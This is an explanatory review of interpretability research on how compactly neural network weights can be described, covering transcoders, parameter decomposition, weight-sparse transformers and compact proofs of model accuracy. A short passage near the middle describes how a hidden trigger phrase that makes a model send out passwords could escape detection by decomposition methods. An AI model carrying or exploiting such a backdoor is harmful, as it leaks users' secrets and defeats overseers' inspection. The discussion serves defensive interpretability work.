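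Removing weights according to their helpfulness might leave fewer of them. In the random sample, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. About 44% would be positive even if every weight that did anything had a tiny effect with a random sign, so the 47.6% figure doesn't prove that nearly half the weights are useful. But when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent of the sample were still helpful. That would mean tens of millions of helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

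Most of these weights contribute very little. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of virtual weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the top 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. In the sample, the total harm from harmful weights was about a thirteenth of the total helpfulness of the helpful ones. Nobody has built the model with 8 million weights, since doing so would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. That model might not keep 90% of the original's gain, because the effect of removing many weights together isn't the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

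### Weights that act together

A test that removes one weight at a time can count too many weights as helpful. In the toy pentagon, one overlap was useful partly because it offset the network's bias. Similarly, some weights in the language model may help only by cancelling interference from other weights, and an explanation could leave out both those weights and the interference they cancel. Olah and colleagues also caution that when features are impure, keeping interference weights can slightly lower the loss.

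The test can also miss helpful weights. If either of two weights is enough to activate a feature, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless. Testing every combination of *n* weights takes 2^n runs, which is impossible for even a hundred weights.

Arora and colleagues' ranking method deals with this problem by learning which weights work well together. At each training step, the method randomly chooses how many weights to keep, partly switches off the lowest-scoring ones, and adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss. In the toy network, the ranking ordered the interference weights by how helpful they were. Turner and colleagues suspect that no scoring method would make their model much sparser in its present basis. Applying a learned ranking to its 331 million weights would be a good test of that view.

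### A description longer than the weights

At 16 bits per parameter, the transformer takes 46 million bits. If we keep only the 2.43% of virtual weights that account for 90% of the helpfulness, and they are scattered through the table without a pattern, just listing their positions takes about 55 million bits. So in this basis, the readable description is longer than the original weights even after we remove the interference.

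The shortest descriptions of the model don't list virtual weights. The transformer's matrices determine the direct weight from "IN" to "utions" along with every useful direct weight, so including this interference doesn't make the description longer. Deleting it from the table does, because we then need to specify which entries to delete. The rule "delete every weight whose effectiveness is below this threshold" is short, but applying it means running the model on hundreds of millions of tokens. A reader who wants to understand the model without running it on that much text needs a list of the entries to delete.

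The list isn't completely self-contained either, because calculating the transcoder's correction requires the output of the original MLP layer, which has about 520,000 weights. The researchers kept this correction in place when they scored the virtual weights. Neither the features nor the scores explain this part of the model's computation.

These results show that one kind of explanation of the model, a list of connections between tokens, positions and these features, is long. They don't rule out a short explanation of another kind.

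### Would a better basis be shorter?

Turner and colleagues blame the basis more than the model. They suggest, for example, that the model might group tokens by language or part of speech. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, 1,500 begin words, and after any word-ending token the model raises the score of every word-beginning token by the same amount. Describing this token by token takes 1.5 million weights. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,500 assignments of tokens to features and one connection between the features. They also acknowledge that several of their transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and that the four attention heads probably do too.

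In the 2025 post *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori tried to train a basis with few connections. Drori trained dictionaries of features for Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, together with masks that permanently disconnect most pairs of features. In a version with about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable. But the reconstructions were poor and many features never activated, so Drori drew no firm conclusion about the approach.

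One difficulty is choosing how general the features should be. If a dictionary has separate features for "elephant", "lizard" and "cat", a later feature may need hundreds of connections when one from an "animal" feature would be enough. But the model may use the general feature in some contexts and the specific ones in others, and a dictionary that includes both can count the same information twice.

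To test a new basis, researchers would describe the same model in it, remove as many connections as possible, and count the bits needed for the remaining connections and the definitions of the units. The definitions matter because the transcoder's matrices alone contain about 2.1 million numbers, nearly three-quarters as many as the whole transformer. If the total came to well under 46 million bits and the outputs still matched, the current basis would have been a large part of the problem. If increasingly good dictionaries kept leaving tens of millions of connections, that would count against the researchers' view without fully refuting it, because another basis might always do better.

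The test has to compare outputs as well as length. Drori warns in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that pruning can find small, readable circuits that weren't really present in the original model. The remaining connections also have to be understandable. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used an automated search to find short descriptions of when individual weights matter, then tested them on new data. The search succeeded for only 5–9% of the nonzero weights in ordinary transformers and 17–35% in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* found that training models this way reduces their capability.

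A better basis can't shorten the arbitrary part of what the model has learned. Much of its task is to predict the next fragment of a word, and spelling has many exceptions that no grouping of tokens captures. If the model stores no more than the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that other researchers measured in well-trained transformers, it holds at most 6 to 10 million bits of arbitrary content. So a description several times shorter than the weights is possible, but it could still take up about a megabyte.

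More training might also change the result. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues interference became more regular with longer training. Larger models are harder to measure. Most of them use normalization, which makes the effect of a virtual weight depend on the input. In a model with several layers, a feature can also influence the output through many later features and attention heads. Turner and colleagues say their two scores may still help interpret direct effects on the output in other models, but that the scores don't scale well to frontier models for the remaining families.

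## Splitting a model's weights into parts that each input uses sparingly

The readable description of a one-layer language model was longer than the model's weights, but only part of it applies to any one input. When the current token is "IN", for example, the direct weights from the other 4,095 tokens have no effect. An explanation of a network could therefore be long overall but short for each input.

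If a network stores a table of a million arbitrary facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, and has a separate component for each fact, describing all the components takes about 10 million bits, the minimum for such a table. Explaining one answer requires only the component that produced it. That takes 30 bits: 20 to identify the component and 10 to state its content. Doubling the number of facts adds 10 million bits to the total description but only 1 bit to the explanation of each answer.

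This is consistent with the counting argument, which limits explanations of the whole table. But for any network, we can write "on this input, the output is that", which is short, accurate and useless. Short explanations of single inputs are worth having only if the components are real parts of the network.

### Components that add up to the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for real parts by splitting the weights themselves. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

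W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each component reads the input along one direction, *v*, and writes to the output along another, *u*. The matrix Δ is whatever the components leave over. A linear associative memory already has this form, with one component for each stored fact. The curvature edit on OLMo-2 also split matrices this way, but it ranked the pieces by their average importance over many texts, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues ask which ones matter on each input. They impose four requirements:

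1. The components and the leftover matrix add up to the original weights.
2. As few components as possible matter on any one input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

To apply the second and third requirements, the researchers use an auxiliary network that gives every component an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. They then multiply the component by a number between *g* and 1. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. During training, they try both random strengths and strengths an optimizer picks to do as much damage as possible.

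The third requirement excludes made-up components. Suppose a matrix doubles every vector. We could invent a thousand components, one for each training example, each of which doubles its own example. Using only the matching component would give the right output every time, but the decomposition would be a lookup table of the training data and wouldn't show that the matrix doubles every vector. It fails the requirement because the examples overlap, so partly switching on the supposedly unimportant components makes the output too large and turns it in the wrong direction.

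The requirement also covers components that cancel each other. Removing both may change nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so Bushnaq and colleagues count both as important.

The fourth requirement is harder to define. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a component, so that the component matters whenever either mechanism does. The researchers discourage this with a penalty that is larger for one component used half the time than for two components each used a quarter of the time. They justify the penalty by description length. Rounding errors in a frequently used component do damage on more inputs, so its numbers need more precision. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a component used four times as often needs one more bit per number.

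### Ten thousand components in a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, but not the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Of the 38,912 available components, 9,972 were in use, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token.

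Many of the components have recognizable roles. One responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The researchers made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces by changing the direction in which a single component writes. They admit they picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects.

The decomposition's performance depends on which components stay on. The last column of the table gives the share of total training compute at which the original model had the same loss as the decomposition.

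| Components switched on | Loss (nats per token) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without the leftover matrix | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, at random permitted strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the roughly 205 important components at each token raises the loss by 0.23 nats. This increase is less than 3% of the model's improvement over uniform guessing, but it cancels the gains from the last 88% of training. Because late training reduces the loss only slightly, the same explanation can score very well on one measure of fidelity and poorly on another. Partly switching on the "unimportant" components lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so some of them are useful.

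A component contains 1,536 numbers if it belongs to an attention matrix and 3,840 if it belongs to an MLP matrix. The 205 components used at a token therefore contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, at most 3% as many as the 28 million weights in the original matrices. All 9,972 components together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the complete set may be no smaller than the original weights.

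Choosing the right components also takes computation. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, the network that assigns importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Removing components and observing the output could establish their importance instead, but a reader with only the list of components wouldn't know which ones to look up.

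The number of components in use seems to depend more on the model than on the method. When the researchers varied the number of available components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, in contrast, used nearly every feature available to them.

It is less clear what happened to the model's memorized facts. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 28 million weights could store 5.7 million facts of 10 bits each. If the model holds anything like that many, ten thousand components are too few for each fact to have its own. Either many facts share a component, or the method treats them as too rare to matter. This experiment therefore doesn't test the ideal case of a table with one component per fact.

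### How interference limits the test

An optimizer given enough steps can still break this decomposition by changing only the strengths of components marked as unimportant. After 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths, the KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 nats. After 320 steps it was 40 nats, and the output no longer resembled the original.

Part of this failure may be unavoidable. In a linear associative memory with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 random facts, the cross-talk on a wrong answer stays near 0.1 only because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If an adversary removes every fact that contributes negatively, the rest add up to about 3.2, and the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, which scores 1. Yet a query to this memory plainly depends on one stored fact, and we want an explanation to mention only that fact.

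Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same strengths across a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the noise on one input. They don't know how much robustness to demand, but they think a better decomposition could be much more robust than theirs. They concede that inactive mechanisms play a small part in the computation, so a description without them is only mostly faithful. They think leaving them out is worthwhile because it makes the description far shorter and rarely changes a prediction.

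### A list of parts is not yet an algorithm

Bushnaq and colleagues caution that a short description of the parameters used on an input is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. The 205 components at a token act together through nonlinear functions. Two components that feed the same neuron may have no effect separately but a large effect together, so knowing what each does alone isn't enough to calculate the result. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

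They drew attribution graphs for particular predictions, showing how strongly each component influenced later components. Such a graph records the size of each influence but not the function that produced it, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

The size of these graphs also depends on how strict the test is. Given text that opens an angle bracket and continues with "u", a comma and "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 55%. A graph of 14 components reproduced this prediction with all other components switched off, but it failed completely when an optimizer could switch some of them partly back on. For the same text cut off after "u", a graph that could withstand the optimizer needed 162 components.

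Arora and colleagues found similarly sparse use without learning any components. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in simple sentences. They fixed the other neurons at their averages, which is a weaker test than letting an adversary choose the strengths.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs became prominent through work at Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with up to 30 million learned features, of which roughly a hundred are active at each token. They found that the virtual weights between features were often hard to interpret because of interference. Their graphs largely avoid this problem by multiplying each virtual weight by its source feature's activation on the prompt, so interference weights from inactive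 features contribute nothing.

The graph describes a version of the model built for that one prompt. It keeps the attention patterns fixed and adds whatever corrections are needed to reproduce the original output exactly. Without those corrections, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.)

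A full graph for a single prompt can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They score each graph's completeness, roughly the share of the inputs to its important nodes that come from features in the graph. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

A graph of active features can also omit the reason for an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan because these features are inactive, but inactive features don't appear in the graph. Researchers found them by comparing such prompts with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

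The same problem affects attempts to clean up the complete table of virtual weights. Deleting every weight between features that never occur together, on the assumption that it is interference, can delete weights the model uses. When one feature reliably suppresses another, the weight between them is the reason they never occur together.

### Training with mostly zero weights

A developer can also make the network itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

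One circuit uses nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. The explanation covers the whole task, so researchers don't have to redo it for each prompt.

It can also predict behaviour on new inputs. Another circuit recognizes nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The OpenAI researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

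Sparse weights don't reduce the number of bits needed to store arbitrary facts. The model can store them only in the values and positions of its nonzero weights, and the counting argument applies to both. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits for each nonzero weight. These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, so the researchers expect that frontier models can't be built this way.

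In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori replicated the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested how far to trust those circuits. In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to have learned this nonsense task, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

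Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun refers to the first. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the other gender. Many of the circuits did badly on sentences where both people had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

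Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that anyone can get almost any result from a large network by choosing to remove nodes whose effects cancel in the right way. The researcher suggested testing circuits against random or adversarial removals.

### Inputs nobody has examined

If investigators explain 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind would reveal a problem. That still allows about 300,000 problems in a billion prompts, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. Unusual prompts can also be the hardest to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an unexplained error.

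Explanations of separate inputs may add up to an understanding of the whole model. If a decomposition passes the third requirement, the components needed for one input don't disturb the output on another, so investigators can combine the two sets and still explain both. Covering more and more inputs would eventually mean understanding all 10,000 or so components and their interactions. But for a table of a million arbitrary facts, explaining 10,000 queries covers at most 10,000 entries and gives no information about the rest.

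A dangerous entry, such as a phrase that triggers the model to send out passwords, could also be missing from the list of components. If the phrase never occurs in the text used for the decomposition, removing the entry's weights wouldn't change any output on that text, so nothing would lead the method to mark them as important. They could end up in the leftover matrix, or in one of the nearly 29,000 components that Bushnaq and colleagues counted as unused.

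## Proofs about a transformer that finds the largest number: what unexplained noise costs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas explaining prompts one at a time gives no guarantee about prompts that nobody has examined. Understanding a network should also make such a proof shorter, so Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced proofs as a way to measure explanations. They trained small transformers to find the largest of several numbers, worked out how the transformers do it, and used this to prove how accurate the transformers are. The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, partly because the weights contain small irregularities that hardly affect the answers but take a lot of computation to rule out as a source of errors.

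### Measuring an explanation by a proof

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a percentage from a model's weights, and the argument shows that this percentage never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the researchers' explanation is wrong, the guarantee gets weaker but remains true. Nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. They don't count the time it takes to find the proof.

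Someone who understands nothing about a model can still prove a lower bound on its accuracy by running it. Gross describes this as the baseline in the podcast interview AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). Running a perfect model on half of all inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate, and running it on all of them proves that it is 100% accurate. An explanation is useful if it leads to a better guarantee than this baseline for the same amount of computation.

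The length of a proof is different from the description length of the network. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has only 8,320 parameters, or about 133,000 bits at 16 bits each. Proving what they do on every input takes far more work than writing them down. Gross told AXRP that a proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A large dictionary of features can help even if it is longer than the original weights, because only a few features are active on each input.

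### How the transformer finds the largest number

The input is a sequence of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and 32-dimensional vectors. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and these averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The attention head gives each number in the sequence a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to take a weighted average of what it reads from the numbers. The score rises steadily with the number, so increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the sequence is 12, 30, 49, 50, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49. It then copies what it attends to into the scores for the possible answers, and 50 gets the highest score.

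The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. When the researchers removed the influence of position on attention, average accuracy was 99.93%.

An attention score depends on the number being scored and on the last number in the sequence, so all the scores fit in a 64-by-64 table, which is the product of four weight matrices. Ideally, every row would be the same list of rising scores, and the real table comes very close. When Gross and colleagues split it into separate patterns, the strongest was about 620 times as strong as the next. The explanation "larger numbers get more attention" covers only this main pattern.

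### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The longest proof checks all 64⁴ (16.8 million) sequences and gives the exact accuracy in about a minute. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, the same method would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

Some understanding of how the model works makes the proof about 4 million times shorter, and the proof still guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The head gets the right answer by attending mainly to one number, and everything else it reads is a possible source of error. Because attention takes an average, a mixture of other numbers can't do more harm than the most harmful of them would do alone. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. That leaves on the order of 64³,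 or 262,000, combinations.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using the fact that numbers much smaller than the largest get very little attention. If all the other numbers are far enough below the largest, it hardly matters which they are, so the proof can assume the most harmful ones. The necessary gap is usually between 1 and 5. The proof counts sequences with smaller gaps as errors, which lowers the accuracy it guarantees by about 7 percentage points in the model they studied most closely.

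Finding the worst case for each part of an error separately weakens the guarantee further. Suppose an error is the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number. If we find the worst case for each term separately, we may assume that the number is 5 in one term and 60 in the other, even though it can have only one value. The researchers reduced this problem by moving the average of one term into the other before looking for worst cases. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

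| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoid calculating the full attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Also bound the attention noise one matrix at a time | 2 million | 31.6% |

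The last two proofs save almost no computation overall, because Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying without multiplying out the matrices responsible for it. But they show how much the guaranteed accuracy falls when we check attention with less computation.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models. They also tested 604 models trained on longer sequences or a larger range of numbers. For sequences of 20 numbers between 0 and 63, the proof based on three different numbers guaranteed 88.4% accuracy and ran in under two minutes. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be better for models whose attention table was closer to the ideal pattern, which suggests that more accurate explanations lead to better guarantees.

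### How small errors compound

Suppose a calculation contains *n* small errors, each of size *e*, and we don't know their signs. In the worst case they all have the same sign and add up to *ne*. If the signs are independent, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically about *e*√*n*. For 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is 1. A proof that uses only the sizes of the errors has to allow for a total of 100.

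Multiplying matrices makes the problem worse. The errors in the attention table build up as follows:

1. Remove the main regular patterns from each of the four matrices. The remaining entries look like random noise and roughly follow a bell curve.
2. Multiply two of the remainders. Each entry of the result is a sum of 32 products, some positive and some negative. If the products are all about the same size, the worst case is √32, or 5.7, times the typical sum.
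3. Multiply all four. Each entry is now a sum of 32³, or 32,768, products, and the worst case is about 181 times the typical sum.
4. Every further matrix of this width multiplies the overestimate by another 5.7.

Gross and colleagues measured this effect in one of their models by comparing several upper bounds on how much the leftover noise could change the difference between two attention scores in the same row.

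| Method | Limit on the change |
|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices (exact answer) | 1.85 |
| Multiply out some of them and assume the worst for the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the most that each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Assume the worst about the entries, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply together the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 6.9 on this scale. The real noise is about a quarter of that, too little to make the head prefer a smaller number. But a proof that can only show the noise is at most 97 can't rule out the head preferring a number 14 lower than the largest. Only about 40% of sequences have a gap that wide between the largest number and the next, so it isn't surprising that proofs of this kind guarantee just 32% accuracy. A limit of 2,732 is useless because it corresponds to a gap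 of about 400, and the numbers only go up to 63.

The overestimate of 97 is 52 times 1.85, a smaller factor than the 181 in the simplified calculation. One reason is that 1.85 is the largest of more than 100,000 differences rather than a typical one.

Noise that hardly affects a model's behaviour can therefore account for most of the computation needed to prove a guarantee about the model. Gross told AXRP that he thought deleting the leftover noise from the attention table improved the model. Yet a proof must either include the full multiplication or give a much weaker guarantee.

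The noise isn't perfectly random. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random numbers of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The real value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations higher. They suspect that training tolerates more noise for large numbers because, when the largest number is high, the next one is more likely to be far below it. Treating the noise as random would give a roughly correct but slightly low estimate of its size. Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates of the typical case might replace worst-case proofs, but such estimates wouldn't be guarantees.

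### Why not just do the multiplication?

In a model this small, multiplying four matrices takes very little time. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether it would be much of a problem in a large one. Gross agreed that the multiplication would be manageable. The difficulty is that most networks have nonlinear functions between the matrices. Nobody can multiply matrices together across a nonlinear function, because its effect depends on the input. Working out the exact effect of the noise then takes about as much work as running the network on every input.

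Some of the noise is interference from circuits that are useful on other inputs, so developers can't just delete it. Random feature directions rarely overlap much, but proving that a particular set of directions has little overlap means checking every pair. Gross believes that a much faster check would require solving open problems in computer science, unless the directions are arranged systematically in a way that makes their overlaps easy to bound.

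What a weak guarantee implies about an explanation is less clear. Gross and colleagues treat it as a sign that our understanding is incomplete. But they also suspect that random errors often fail to build up for no short, human-readable reason. If so, someone could understand every regular part of a network and still get a weak guarantee. The length of a proof then depends on both the quality of the explanation and the amount of noise, and we can't tell from a single bad result which is responsible.

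### A short explanation of an MLP

The transformers that find the largest number have no MLP layers, which are usually harder to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact explanation of the MLP layer in a transformer that adds two numbers *a* and *b* and wraps around at 59. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent numbers as angles, but had described the MLP only by listing its outputs for all possible inputs.

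Averaging the representations of *a* and *b* gives an angle of k(a + b)/2, where *k* sets how quickly the angle changes as the numbers increase. The MLP has to double this angle to get k(a + b). Each neuron has its own angle φ, which shifts its input, and its output weights are shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve:

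∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and *c* is a possible answer. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to this area. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct sum, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The model does this for a handful of values of *k* and adds up the results.

One formula summarizes the main computation of 512 neurons. The approximation's true error was only 3–5% in the model that Yip and colleagues studied in detail. But when they calculated a guarantee in time proportional to the number of neurons, their upper bound on the error was 48–70%. Their proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the errors of all the rectangles have the same sign. In fact, areas with too many rectangles often lie next to areas with too few, so the errors partly cancel. They don't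 know how to account for this cancellation with little computation.

In 100 of the 151 trained models, every neuron used matching frequencies for its input and output. Across the different values of *k* in these models, the approximation's true error was below 10% in 82% of cases. For those cases, the median guaranteed limit on the error was 40%, compared with 85% for a simpler limit that ignores the explanation.

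The result shows that an MLP can have a short mechanism even when it looks like a lookup table to researchers who have only listed its outputs. This MLP computes a rule, so it is reasonable to expect a short explanation. The result doesn't suggest that a layer full of arbitrary facts would have one.

### Comparing rival explanations

Proofs can also help decide between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine permutations. In one task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. Two research teams had already published different explanations of how such networks work.

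Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found additional structure in the weights and proposed a new explanation that combines parts of both. In their idealized version of the network, the score for an answer *z* to the inputs *x* and *y* depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes *x*. This combination leaves all five objects in place exactly when *z* is correct. The 1.7 million choices of *x*, *y* and *z* therefore reduce to 120 cases.

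The real networks only approximate this symmetry, so the proof has to bound how far they depart from it. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times faster than checking every input, a small speedup compared with the factor of 4 million for finding the largest number. Unlike the earlier explanations, the new one supports strong guarantees for many of the networks, which is more useful than the speedup.

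### Making the noise smaller

Gross told AXRP that he was advising projects on fine-tuning networks to contain less noise. Another of his projects uses a crosscoder, a dictionary of features trained on all of a network's layers at once. The proof first assumes that the dictionary describes the network perfectly, then bounds how wrong this assumption could be. This requires checking how much each pair of features interacts, so the computation needed grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary with a million features would need on the order of a trillion runs of the network.

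*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies formal guarantees to the narrower question of how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models such as GPT-2 can depart from the layers they stand in for when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. In GPT-2, this calculated error grew in later layers. The errors found by searching for bad inputs grew too, so the increase doesn't come only from overly cautious proofs.

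Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to keep its worst-case error small. The guaranteed limit on the error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81% to about 14. Training can therefore remove at least some of the error in an explanation. But only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features could be proved to stay among the strongest after a change of wording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of paraphrases that replace a single word.

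They had to check each layer separately because current methods can't handle a whole language model. Their guarantees therefore don't cover how errors build up across layers.

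## Random networks whose average output can be calculated without sampling

Because random errors largely cancel, an estimate of the typical case can be much closer to the truth than a worst-case proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested this idea on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of these networks using far less computation than running them on enough random inputs to get a similarly accurate estimate.

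### What the weights are needed for

One of these networks has 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and 256 outputs. Its 327,680 weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/256. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 5.2 million bits, and they have no pattern that would make the description much shorter. The inputs are also drawn from a normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to find the average of each output over all such inputs.

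ARC researcher Michael Winer points out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that a random string has nearly the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, yet "it's random" describes everything important about it. For a random network, that description gives an estimate of zero for the average output, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. But in a network with one hidden layer, a particular output's true average is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, so a better estimate has to use the actual weights.

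The usual way to estimate a network's average output is by sampling, or running the network on *N* random inputs and averaging the results. The mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by *N*, so halving the typical error takes four times as many runs. Wu and colleagues instead estimate the average from all the network's weights, without running any inputs through it.

### Carrying statistics from layer to layer

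One simple example is a neuron that multiplies two inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, their weighted sum also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The neuron's average output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs over 10,000 random inputs would estimate this number only to within about 0.006.

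Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow bell curves and are slightly correlated. But each neuron in a wide random network adds up hundreds of inputs with random weights, and such sums nearly follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe each layer by statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve and are all zero for an exact bell curve.

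If we track cumulants up to order *K* = 2, the calculation for a network that replaces negative numbers with zero runs as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1 and no correlations.
2. Pass these statistics through the weight matrix *W*. The list of averages μ becomes Wμ, and the table of variances and covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step adds no error.
3. Treat each neuron's input as a bell curve with the average and variance from step 2. A formula then gives the average and variance of the neuron's output.
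4. For each pair of neurons, multiply their covariance by the probability that the first neuron's input is positive, and again by the same probability for the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, then multiply the averages by the last matrix.

Step 4 is an approximation that leaves out terms containing the square or higher powers of the covariance. In a network of width *n*, two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n. For 256 neurons this is 0.06, and its square is only 0.004. A neuron's own variance isn't small, so step 3 calculates it separately. When Wu and colleagues used the approximation for the variances too, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

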